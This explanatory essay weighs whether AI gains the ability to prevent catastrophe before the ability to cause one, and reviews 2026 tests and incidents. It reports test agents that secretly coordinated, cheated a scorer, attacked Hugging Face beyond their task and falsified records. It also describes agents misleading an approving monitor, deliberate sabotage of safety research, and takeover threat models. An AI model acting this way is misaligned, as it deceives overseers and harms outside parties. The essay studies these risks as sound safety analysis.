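Alignment research is the most important job people hope to give to weaker AI. In 2025 Joe Rogero, who writes on AI risk, argued that no AI is likely to be both good enough for that job and too weak to be dangerous. He was responding to a thought experiment by Greenblatt about AIs that surpass the top human experts in AI research, safety research and philosophy.

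Rogero points out that such AIs would also be extremely fast and could run in huge numbers, which might already be enough to take over the world. They would probably also realise that they had a reason to try. Human instructions are full of conflicts and ambiguities, and an AI that stopped to ask about each one would never finish anything, so it would have to resolve them itself. To do that well, it would have to be good at understanding and reconciling competing values, which would probably make it good at understanding its own. Its job would also be to think about the motives of AI systems for the equivalent of years. Rogero thinks it would be extremely likely to find out if its goals differed from its developers'.

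He doubts that developers could use a gap between the two levels even if one existed. Their tools are too crude to keep an AI within such a narrow range, and companies racing for more capability would go straight past it. An AI "smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to successfully rebel" seems to him an unstable equilibrium at best.

Greenblatt concedes much of this. He doesn't claim that AIs too weak to rebel could do all safety research, and he says that if people left all of it to AIs, those AIs would be able to take over almost by definition. He hopes to proceed in stages. Weaker AIs, which might be misaligned but which people could keep under control, would add a great deal of labour to the narrower problem of making somewhat more capable AIs trustworthy enough to defer to. The more capable AIs wouldn't need to share all human values, and he thinks it reasonably likely that AIs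 at that level won't scheme by default. Weaker AIs might also help people buy time or enhance human intelligence.

Rogero replied that the dispute depends on what "good enough" means. He believes that partial alignment adds basically no safety until developers have very nearly solved the whole problem. One reader compared alignment to an excavation, where enough workers with shovels will eventually clear the sand but will never get through any bedrock beneath it. In this analogy, bedrock stands for any problems that need a different kind of breakthrough, which no amount of human-level AI labour would produce.

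Another reader brought up Agent-3, an AI in the *AI 2027* scenario that is misaligned but doesn't scheme against its developers. Agent-3 looks like the combination Rogero considers so unlikely. But in the scenario it more or less tries to align its successor and fails, partly because it can't tell success from failure, so an AI can be too harmless to rebel and still be unable to align its successor.

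Rogero and Greenblatt disagree less about the order of the thresholds than it seems, since both expect an AI that can do the whole job unsupervised to be past the harm threshold. They differ on whether alignment can be split into pieces that weaker systems can work on and people can check. Christiano thinks checking an answer is much easier than producing one in virtually every field of research, which supports Greenblatt's view. But testing an alignment method on weaker AIs may not reveal a flaw that appears only in a very powerful one.

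### One success against many

The power to harm may also come first because it requires less. A single dangerous skill may be enough to gain a major strategic advantage, while a protector has to do every part of its job and may face many attempts to cause harm.

A toy calculation gives some idea of the size of the handicap. Suppose protection requires five separate abilities, while any one of three others is enough for a catastrophe. If all eight are equally likely to arrive in any order, the chance that all five protective abilities arrive before the first harmful one is 5! × 3! ÷ 8!, or 1 in 56.

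| Protective abilities the AI must supply | Harmful abilities that would be enough | Chance that protection is complete first |
|---|---|---|
| Five | Three | 1.8% |
| Two, because people supply the rest | Three | 10% |
| Five | One, because defences block the others | 17% |
| Two | One | 33% |

Real abilities don't arrive in random order. The same research improves many of them at once, and some harmful abilities may be harder than the protective ones. For example, if an AI could find flaws in software long before it could design a pathogen, defenders would have some time to fix their computers. The calculation is most useful for comparing remedies. Taking work away from the AI and closing off routes to catastrophe both improve the odds, and doing both helps much more than either alone.

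### Carlsmith's sweet spot

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the most careful case for a period in which AI helps more than it threatens, in *AI for AI safety* (2025). He describes two feedback loops. In one, better AI speeds up research that makes AI more capable. In the other, people safely use AI to improve their ability to make new systems safe, judge the risks, and hold back when necessary. The second loop has to outpace the first or restrain it.

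Carlsmith calls the most promising period the "sweet spot", when AI is capable enough to radically improve all three but has no realistic way of disempowering humanity, given the countermeasures in place. Better countermeasures make the sweet spot larger, and AI can help build them. He suggests that if people can hold AI back for only a limited time, it might be best to do so during the sweet spot, when each extra month provides a great deal of useful AI labour.

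An AI can be in the sweet spot without having reached the protective threshold, because it can improve the world's safety, even radically, without securing it for good. A sweet spot could therefore exist even if the full power to protect arrived after the power to harm. People would use the AI in the sweet spot to make later AIs trustworthy before they became dangerous. Carlsmith's "spicy zone" lies beyond the sweet spot, where AI systems could disempower humanity and people rely on them to choose not to.

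Carlsmith isn't sure that the sweet spot exists, or that anyone would stay in it for long. In a footnote he says that AI might become able to disempower humanity before it can radically improve safety. People might also fail to get useful work out of the AI, because they can't judge its quality or because a power-seeking AI deliberately does safety research badly while doing other work well. He also acknowledges that people have reason to distrust anyone who races to the edge of disaster and promises to brake at the last moment.

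The most awkward practical problem may be what Carlsmith calls "uneven capability arrival", where AI systems might become able to automate capabilities research much earlier than safety research. Developers could then apply vast amounts of fast AI labour to making systems more capable while a few slow humans tried to keep them safe. In the next essay of the series, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he calls this a recipe for disaster unless safety needs only a little AI labour or people substantially hold back capabilities.

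### Speeding up the protective tools

If the order isn't fixed, people can try to change it. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends speeding up particular applications that reduce risk. It groups the most promising ones into three clusters:

- tools that help people see what is coming, such as AI forecasters and fact-checkers;
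- tools that help people cooperate, such as automated negotiators and arms inspectors that can be trusted not to leak secrets;
- tools aimed at specific dangers, such as automated alignment research, better information security and screening for pandemic pathogens.

The central claim is that speeding up a defence even slightly could make it arrive before the dangerous capability it protects against. Suppose that in twelve months AI will be able to help people design a pandemic virus, but good screening of orders for genetic material won't be ready for fourteen. Getting the screening ready three months earlier would put it in place a month before the AI capability arrives.

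People could bring an application into use sooner by collecting the specialised data it needs, building tests that developers can use as targets, or writing software that gets more out of existing models. They could also persuade companies and governments to set aside computing power for it, and prepare institutions to adopt it, because even a working tool won't protect anyone if nobody trusts it. Forethought expects these efforts to speed up the most profitable applications by only weeks or months, but neglected ones by perhaps many months or even years.

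Speeding up a good technology is also easier than slowing down a bad one. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, explain that anyone can make a breakthrough without asking permission, whereas an investor who stays out of a risky field may leave room for another investor. People who are building dangerous applications have the same advantage.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe several ways that work on a protective tool could be wasted. Companies might have built the same tool anyway, later automation might make it very easy to reproduce, or a new generation of AI might make it obsolete, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. They argue that a short-lived gain can still be worth having if it comes at a crucial moment. Some of this work could also speed up AI in general. If automating alignment research brought a protective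 tool forward by four months and the corresponding danger forward by one, the net gain would be three months, but the project would do harm if it brought the danger forward by five.

Forethought warns that coordination tools could also help a small clique seize and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could enable extortion or let people lock in decisions before they are wise enough to make them.

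Each successful reversal closes one route to catastrophe or leaves the protective AI with one less task. This helps, but it doesn't by itself put the protective threshold first. A world with excellent pathogen screening could still be destroyed by an attack on some other weakness.

### Superhuman services without a single agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questions the assumption that superhuman ability requires an agent with its own goals. He proposes that AI could develop as a growing collection of services, each performing a limited task. A superhuman translator, for example, might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and engineering, but would use it only to translate. Developing new services would itself be a service, so AI could rapidly improve AI without any single system rewriting itself.

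In this picture, people would have, or could readily have, superhuman services before anyone built a superhuman agent, and could use those services to prepare for such agents. Drexler suggests that AI systems should compete to design attacks and defences in simulations that resolve every doubt in the attackers' favour but give the defenders far more resources. People would then install the defences that withstood the attacks, along with enough surveillance to limit what any untrustworthy actor could physically do. He argues that even unaligned superintelligent agents need not be able to take over a world prepared in this way.

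Drexler contrasts Bostrom's cognitive superpowers, each of which only one agent can have at a time, with "supercapabilities", abilities that are enormous by today's standards but that many systems might share. A superintelligent agent that arrives in a world full of equally capable services would have supercapabilities but no superpowers. Spreading the defenders' strength over many limited services that people direct also offers a way around the containment argument, because no single system would need enough power to overrule the world.

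Drexler makes a better case that agents could come after the power to protect than that the power to harm would. The harm threshold includes misuse, and a service that designs defences against pathogens would need a great deal of information about pathogens, which could be misused. He acknowledges that AI services could empower bad actors and that anyone with a full set of them could use them to build a dangerous agent. The preparation he describes would need to happen before then and "unopposed", which assumes that the people with the best services cooperate or are well ahead of those who don't. Developers have also put great effort into general-purpose agents since he wrote. That doesn't refute his claim that services would be a safer way to get the same benefits, but it makes it riskier to count on having the services first.

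### How long would the window be?

If the protective threshold comes first, the time between the two thresholds is a window in which people could act. A simple formula relates its length to the pace of progress. Suppose that the length of task an AI can complete doubles every *D* months, that an AI reaches the protective threshold at task length *P*, and that it reaches the harm threshold at task length *H*. Getting from *P* to *H* takes log₂(*H*/*P*) doublings, so

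window = *D* × log₂(*H*/*P*)

The table uses two of the published estimates of the doubling time, four months and 89 days.

| *H*/*P* | Doublings | Window at four months per doubling | Window at 89 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5 | 20 months | about 15 months |
| 8 | 3 | 12 months | about 9 months |
| 2 | 1 | 4 months | about 3 months |
| 1 | 0 | none | none |
| 1/4 | −2 | none: harm comes 8 months earlier | none: harm comes about 6 months earlier |

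Task length is only a stand-in for capability. Two AIs with the same time horizon on software tasks could differ greatly in biology or persuasion, and neither threshold depends on the AI alone. Nobody knows *H* or *P*, and modest errors in them matter a lot. If the best guess for the ratio is 8 but each length could be wrong by a factor of four in either direction, then at four months per doubling the result ranges from a 28-month window to the power to harm arriving four months before the power to protect.

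The window also shrinks if progress accelerates. With a ratio of 8, if the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, the window falls from 12 months to just under 10. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) is even more sceptical. It considers a plan to build an AI that is expert at AI research, have it solve alignment, and only then deploy AGI, but it expects no discrete "AGI moment" and no clear gap in time after AI becomes capable of expert-level research on its own. If abilities arrive gradually and in different places, people may not notice that the window has opened.

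If the task length AI can handle doubles every four months, defences that double the length it needs to do irreversible harm add four months to the window. Help from people that halves the length it needs to protect also adds four months. Slowing progress to one doubling a year would stretch a 12-month window to three years. But if the power to harm comes first, the same slowdown would stretch the dangerous period too, from eight months to two years when the ratio is 1/4. In that case it would be better to stop before the harm threshold, or to use the extra time to lower the protective threshold.

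A window also has to be long enough for the work. If governments need 18 months to negotiate inspections and install the equipment, a 12-month window is too short, however capable the AI is.

The leader's advantage over its rivals also matters. If the ratio is 8 and the leader is six months ahead when it stops improving its AI at the protective threshold, its nearest rival needs another 18 months to reach the harm threshold. Even when the harm threshold comes first, a large enough lead could still give the leader time to develop protection before a rival could cause harm. With a ratio of 1/4 and a ten-month lead, the leader would reach the protective threshold two months before its rival reached the harm threshold. For the eight months before the leader reached the protective threshold, though, it would be running an AI that could cause a catastrophe but couldn't yet prevent one, so its plan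 would depend on having already aligned that AI.

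## What do the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show about the order?

Nobody has shown that any existing AI is past either threshold, but tests and incidents from 2026 give some idea of which component abilities are arriving first. Breaking into a company's computers is still far from taking control of humanity, just as fixing a known fault in another AI is far from keeping the world safe for good.

### Attacks on practice networks

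The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, built a cyber range that imitates a corporate network. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

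In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview also completed another range, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes that range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

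With only ten attempts each, two equally good versions that succeed about half the time would differ by at least three successes in about a quarter of comparisons, so the rise from three to six could well be luck. The success on the industrial range is better evidence that the newer version was stronger. AISI may also be underestimating these models, since they kept improving as it gave them more compute.

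A more important limit is that the networks had no active defenders. The models also started with access and were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own. If a defender had a 5% chance of catching the intruder at each of the 32 steps, an attack that works 60% of the time on an undefended network would work about 12% of the time. That would help any one company a great deal, but an attacker that tried 1,000 similar companies would still get into more than 100 of them.

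Such attacks could do a lot of damage and still fall well short of the harm threshold. Companies can usually restore their systems, and governments would respond. To do something irreversible, an AI would have to beat defenders who learn from its earlier attacks, and AISI's ranges don't test that.

These skills also spread quickly. In July 2026, AISI found that an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, was four to seven months behind the best models at cyber tasks. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A developer that uses its lead to prepare defences may therefore have only about half a year before anyone can download a model with similar attacking skills and without the developer's safeguards.

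### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI has tested AI against better-defended targets. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, the company named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to meet the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. A model can meet this level in either of two ways:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human intervention.
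- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark that asks models to build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra had trained on some of the material, so it assembled 20 serious flaws made public more recently, between June and August. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In sessions led by experts, Astra also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

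This is stronger evidence of dangerous capability than AISI's results, because the targets were software that skilled people had worked hard to secure. It fits the first way of meeting the Critical level better than the second, because finding a way into a browser doesn't show that a model can plan and complete a campaign against a defended organisation. OpenAI's announcement also gives no measure of how much the experts guided Astra, which matters because the Critical level requires a model to work without people.

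If a protector had to sabotage hostile AI projects, it would need the same skill at breaking in. But it would also have to choose the right project and deal with the owner's response, and Astra's results are evidence only about the break-in.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and Greenblatt, whose work on deference assumes that AIs can be trustworthy enough to take over safety research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

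OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark in which each had to break into a program using one particular flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other. In less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

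The agents didn't need the attack even to cheat. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. They held these answers back because they thought the scorer would check how they had obtained them, but OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

The agents' cooperation is the most worrying part. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, and one coordinated the work of hundreds of others. METR counted 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began. Over 90% of them soon joined in, even though they acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contain false records of what an agent did. These records were small and obvious tests, but METR couldn't rule out subtler ones. *Brief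 independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the same investigation, adds that the agents, whose target was the scorer, only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

This was a real crime against a company, and nobody had told the agents to commit it, but it was far from a takeover. The agents were trying to get a better test score, they ran on computers that OpenAI paid for, and their activity fell sharply when many of their runs ended on 12 July. Hugging Face cut off their access the next day. OpenAI had also switched off its anti-hacking filters for the tests, and METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

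Some people who study AI risk fear that a takeover could begin in a similar way, with agents that hide inside an AI company, disable its monitoring and influence the training of later models. The July agents cooperated secretly and tampered with some records. METR did not investigate whether they would have behaved worse in other circumstances, or how far they got into OpenAI's own systems, where the intrusion continued after 13 July.

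The incident also bears on whether AI systems could keep each other honest, as some plans for handing safety work to them require. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model, and copies that share a fault may not report it in each other. But OpenAI hadn't asked these agents to watch each other, and one researcher told METR that the agents' training had rewarded collaboration in some cases. A separate monitor built on a different model might do better.

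METR's own investigation was a small test of AI as a judge of dangerous behaviour. The transcripts were so long that investigators had to leave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that also ran about 5% of the attackers. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis and made it possible to finish in six days. But they also overlooked a large amount of data, invented differences between two datasets, and described a plainly malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. An AI that decided which projects to shut down would need much better judgement than these agents showed.

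### Biological weapons

Evidence on biology is more mixed. On AISI's biology questions, people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38%, and the best models now score far higher. AISI warns that knowledge alone doesn't make a model as helpful in the laboratory as a trained researcher, though it has also seen models make considerable progress in writing laboratory instructions and solving practical problems.

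In its July 2026 safety document for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached its CB-1 level, which concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns new ones. It came to the same conclusion about the later Claude Opus 5.5. CB-2 is closer to the harm threshold because most known weapons, though they could kill many people, would be very unlikely to cause an irreversible catastrophe for humanity.

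Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices to test whether AI helps beginners with actual laboratory work. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that is not statistically significant. The two groups were about equal in size, so those percentages correspond to four people and five, and the trial was probably too small to detect even a doubling of the success rate. The novices used models from mid-2025. The trial is good evidence that those models didn't turn most beginners into competent biologists, but it reveals little about how much today's models would help someone who already has training.

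### Fixing known alignment failures

The most encouraging results on the protective side come from alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to repair ten known failures in AI models, including deception, power-seeking, agreeing with users' false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Public tests exist for such failures, so the agents could check whether a repair had worked.

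For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open-weight model. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, got a score and tried again. The agents could read each other's results but weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Each score combined three to five tests using a geometric mean, so a method that brought no improvement on one test scored zero overall.

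The agents reduced all ten failures. For every failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held up on models up to 4.7 times as large. In almost all cases, the gains also held up when another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour in conversation.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. At about $4 an hour each, five agents would cost roughly $130 for that time, excluding the chips, while a researcher at $150 an hour would cost up to $1,200. Starting the agents with a human idea didn't improve their results.

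The contest was unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers had one try each and couldn't test their ideas first, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 scored methods. Even if all 150 had been equally good, luck alone would have made the top score about 2.6 standard errors too high. Still, the result shows that AI can try out many ideas using few resources when each one takes half an hour to test.

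#### A weaker model that trained a stronger one

One smaller experiment comes close to the chain of successors that a protective AI would need. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a model that scores slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on a general index of AI ability. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

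This supports the hope that an AI can align a successor slightly stronger than itself. But people had already defined the ten failures, and Anthropic had already given the early version some alignment training. Sonnet 5 was also optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the 65%, so it may have done worse on failures the audit doesn't cover.

#### Cheating and errors that nobody notices

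Chen and colleagues had another AI check the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating, and it flagged 39, or 2.4%. Most of the agents responsible had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but eight had tried to mislead the AI that approved their plans. None of the cheats became a reported result. The true rate could be higher, because Opus 4.8, the same model that ran the agents, made the final decision on what counted as cheating.

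Honest mistakes may be harder to deal with. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, argues that a research programme could fail even if no AI sabotages it, because much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise. People and AI could overlook the same systematic errors and become confident that a dangerous successor was safe. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this problem by choosing failures that could be tested for, and they warn that their results may not carry over to research without such tests.

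For a protective AI, the failures that no test covers probably matter most. A new kind of failure has no benchmark, and a rare one may not show up in half an hour of training on a small model. Chen and colleagues also expect research on harder failures to slow down, because some may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Capabilities research gets feedback sooner, so it could advance faster.

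### Research without a score

The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much worse when it had no score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested it on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running AI models, and additional money for chips. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agent's work as they would any conference submission.

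The reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without human help, and their first ideas were close to those of the original authors. But they tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets, got weak negative results and presented them as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. They finished with hours to spare and more than half their budget for AI models unspent.

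The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never received an acceptance. The reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study. So current AI can apparently recognise a good deal of bad research without being able to fix it.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But this is unlikely to explain such low scores, and when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, they found nearly all the same weaknesses. Newer models may do better, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful in its November tests, which suggests that the problem remained then.

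The contrast with Chen's results matters a great deal for the protective threshold. An AI responsible for preventing dangerous successors would often have to decide, without being given a score, that a promising approach had failed and start again. If its judgement is poor, running a thousand copies may just repeat the same mistake.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude was writing about 80% of the company's code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the bottleneck had moved to people, who had to review everything Claude wrote. The 80% figure therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic was working five times as fast. If writing code were 40% of the work and AI did all of it instantly, the work as a whole would go only about 1.7 times as fast.

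Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 5 a month later is consistent with this. Using its own measurements, the company found that the model was "not close to substituting for" Anthropic's research staff and had not sped up progress enough to cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration.

Faster AI research could bring either threshold closer, depending on how companies use the extra labour. But if human review is the bottleneck, companies will be tempted to review less, which would make them less likely to catch a bad successor.

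### AI that defends computers

Astra's skill at finding software flaws makes it dangerous, but the same skill could make software safer. OpenAI is reporting the two previously unknown flaws that Astra used in its benchmark to the software's maintainers so they can fix them. In May, AISI wrote that defenders had reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws. Buterin hopes for this kind of defence, in which developers find their own mistakes before attackers do.

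After a flaw is found, someone still has to write a fix and persuade users to install it. Defenders also may not get the best tools in time. OpenAI at first restricted Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and it expected its safeguards to interfere with some legitimate defensive work. This precaution is reasonable, but it delays the defensive use of abilities that others may soon have without restrictions.

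A few organisations have tried AI on their own working systems. AISI had frontier models look for mistakes in the set-up of its cloud computers, and they found some. AISI says its systems are more secure as a result. The methods that took more human effort gave clearer and more useful results, so this was a success for people working with AI rather than for AI alone. The British government is also trying frontier models in its cyber defence. The government's *When AI leaves the lab* cautions that tests in artificial environments give a limited picture of real use.

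These projects make particular attacks harder, which could delay the harm threshold, but they do nothing to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

### Can we trust the developers' own figures?

Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell the models. They have reasons to exaggerate a model's abilities to attract customers, and to understate them to avoid restrictions. OpenAI's decision to rate Astra Critical is fairly believable because it obliged the company to add safeguards and limit access, but it also advertised Astra's skill.

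Reassuring claims about a company's own models deserve more doubt. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI tested whether models would break into surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but the tests cover one kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI already knew about, and a model might behave better because it recognises a test. Zero attempts in 100 tests would still be compatible with a true rate of 3%. At that rate, 10,000 agents would make about 300 attempts, and OpenAI launched more agents than that in July.

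A developer's risk assessment can also go out of date within weeks. In July, Anthropic assessed the overall alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as very low. In September, when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, its strongest models yet at cyber tasks, it wrote that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it more uncertain.

Outside investigators are a better source, though they depend on the companies for access. METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free computing. OpenAI chose the period METR investigated and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Chen and colleagues include Anthropic staff, but they published their code and tests, so others can repeat the work on small models. Outsiders can't repeat the Opus 4.8 experiment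 without Anthropic's unreleased version.

### Which abilities are ahead?

| Ability | Needed for | State of the evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computers | Both | Strong: AISI's ranges, OpenAI's tests of Astra and a real attack |
| Helping to make known biological weapons | Harm | Models have the knowledge, but the practical benefit to novices is unproven |
| Seizing control and keeping it | Harm | Untested: the July agents lost access within days |
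| Fixing known alignment failures | Protection | Good, mostly on small models |
| Discovering unknown alignment failures | Protection | Weak: Kirgis and colleagues found poor judgement on open questions |
| Judging whether an AI is dangerous | Protection | Fast but unreliable in METR's investigation |
| Finding secret AI projects | Protection | No direct test |
| Stopping a state's project without a disaster | Protection | No direct test |
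| Keeping protection going for decades | Protection | No direct test |

Hacking is the most advanced ability in the table, and it is much more useful for causing a catastrophe than for preventing one. AI can already do serious harm short of a catastrophe, and in July it did some without being asked. It has done nothing comparable for prevention, where its best results are help with research that people defined and checked. This is only moderate evidence that an AI acting alone would reach the harm threshold first, because nobody has tested the later stages of either task.

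The gap may partly reflect what is easy to measure. An attacker can tell at once whether it has got into a computer, so developers can train and test hacking automatically. Nobody can score a judgement about an unfamiliar AI so quickly. Slow feedback hides progress in judgement, but it also slows that progress by giving developers less to train on. The lag is therefore probably real, and it may continue until someone finds a better way to teach judgement.

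## Could people and weaker AI do the job without such a system?

The definition of the protective threshold doesn't specify how much of the work the AI must do. Some people who work on AI risk think of the threshold as something a civilisation reaches. They think governments, companies and inspectors could prevent dangerous AI with help from systems no stronger than today's, without anyone building a machine able to overrule everyone else. A united humanity could do this without any AI, but humanity is divided. If AI becomes able to do the harm before it can protect people from it, this may be the only kind of prevention available in time.

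### How planning a pivotal act could backfire

Andrew Critch, who defined prepotent AI with David Krueger, made an early case for this view in two essays. *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (April 2022) argues against a plan he had heard from dozens of people, in which a team builds a safe AGI and uses it to shut down every other AGI project by force. Critch counts as force anything that violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. Examples include hacking a competitor, sending tiny robots to destroy its chips without hurting anyone, and flooding the media with AI-generated campaigns to get it closed down.

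Critch considers the years before such a plan is carried out, whereas most arguments concern what would happen when it is. In those years, the team has to recruit people who are willing to take a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. He expects other institutions to notice and stop cooperating. As the team grows, its members know each other less well and start to suspect colleagues with conventional opinions of wanting to abandon the plan. If they ever get a powerful technology, they will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can shut them down or prepare a defence.

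The intention also affects rivals. Staff change jobs and talk, so other companies will probably find out. A company that knows a competitor plans to destroy its hardware has reason to fear for its employees' safety as well as its property. It will work faster, take more risks and perhaps plan an attack of its own. On this argument, the plan makes the world more dangerous even if nobody carries it out.

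Critch thinks the usual justification for the plan is a fallacy. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully.
2. If the first group with a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI.
3. So the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

He accepts the first two steps, although he would say that "the world", not the group, lets the other projects continue. The third doesn't follow, because a group with AGI has other options. Even before it has AGI, it will probably develop capabilities that it can demonstrate to neutral, influential outsiders who hadn't thought them possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate AI, and no company has to do all the work or make all the judgements itself.

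Critch thinks humanity should develop some hardware-destroying weapons for emergencies, such as electromagnetic pulse devices that could disable an AGI that had leaked onto the internet. But he objects to AGI developers planning and building them.

It is doubtful that demonstrating the danger would lead to regulation. Critics compare the case with gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Plagues are easy to recognize and people have proposed bans, but the world's governments have not jointly banned the research. AI is harder to regulate because its most dangerous faults are difficult to see and there is far more money in it. Critch's supporters might answer that an AI able to overthrow a government would alarm governments more than a virus in a laboratory does.

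Critics also complain that Critch lists the drawbacks of one plan without comparing it with the alternative. A company acting alone might be unlikely to succeed but still more likely to than a hundred governments trying to agree. But this comparison has to include what happens afterwards, when the company would have to hold off hostile governments and then govern, which is much harder than destroying chips.

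A reader of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* more usefully described the dispute as a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build an unlimited superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and someone whom every government obeyed would need no AI. Any realistic plan needs some of both, and the less it has of one, the more it needs of the other. Critch's point about intentions matters here because a team that frightens potential allies will need more capable AI.

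### Many actors instead of one

Critch described his alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (June 2022). He agrees with Yudkowsky that no AI weak enough to be safe could prevent every other AGI with a single act, but he sees this as a reason why nobody should attempt the whole change alone. A pivotal outcome is a change that puts humanity on a safer path. A pivotal process is a way of reaching that outcome through separate actions by many people and institutions.

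Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. It would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed this on the world, and a pivotal process if several companies designed the emitters and several states installed them on their own territory. Critch admits that the example needs more detail before it would make anyone safe, and he doesn't predict that humanity will succeed. He argues only that attempting such a process is safer and more practical than attempting a pivotal act, because the change happens piece by piece, nobody causes alarm by trying to transform the world alone, and no company has to employ people who are willing to violate others' boundaries. Such people might also violate their employer's boundaries and steal the AI on a memory stick.

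In reply, Yudkowsky asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to a country that refused. He also asked whether the result would be a world dictatorship, and whether it would stay friendly to its citizens. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" as his own example to be frank about how frightening such things are, and that a vague plan sounds less frightening than a specific one only because it is vague.

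Other readers found technical problems. Nobody knows how to recognise a rogue AI automatically, so the monitoring software would be complicated and need constant updates, and a capable AI could probably hack it. A detector of unfamiliar AI can't be as simple as a device with fixed code and a single job, which can be extremely hard to hack. The detector would also make mistakes. If the emitters relied on explosives, as one reader thought they might, setting one off because of a false alarm about a computer in another country could look like a missile strike.

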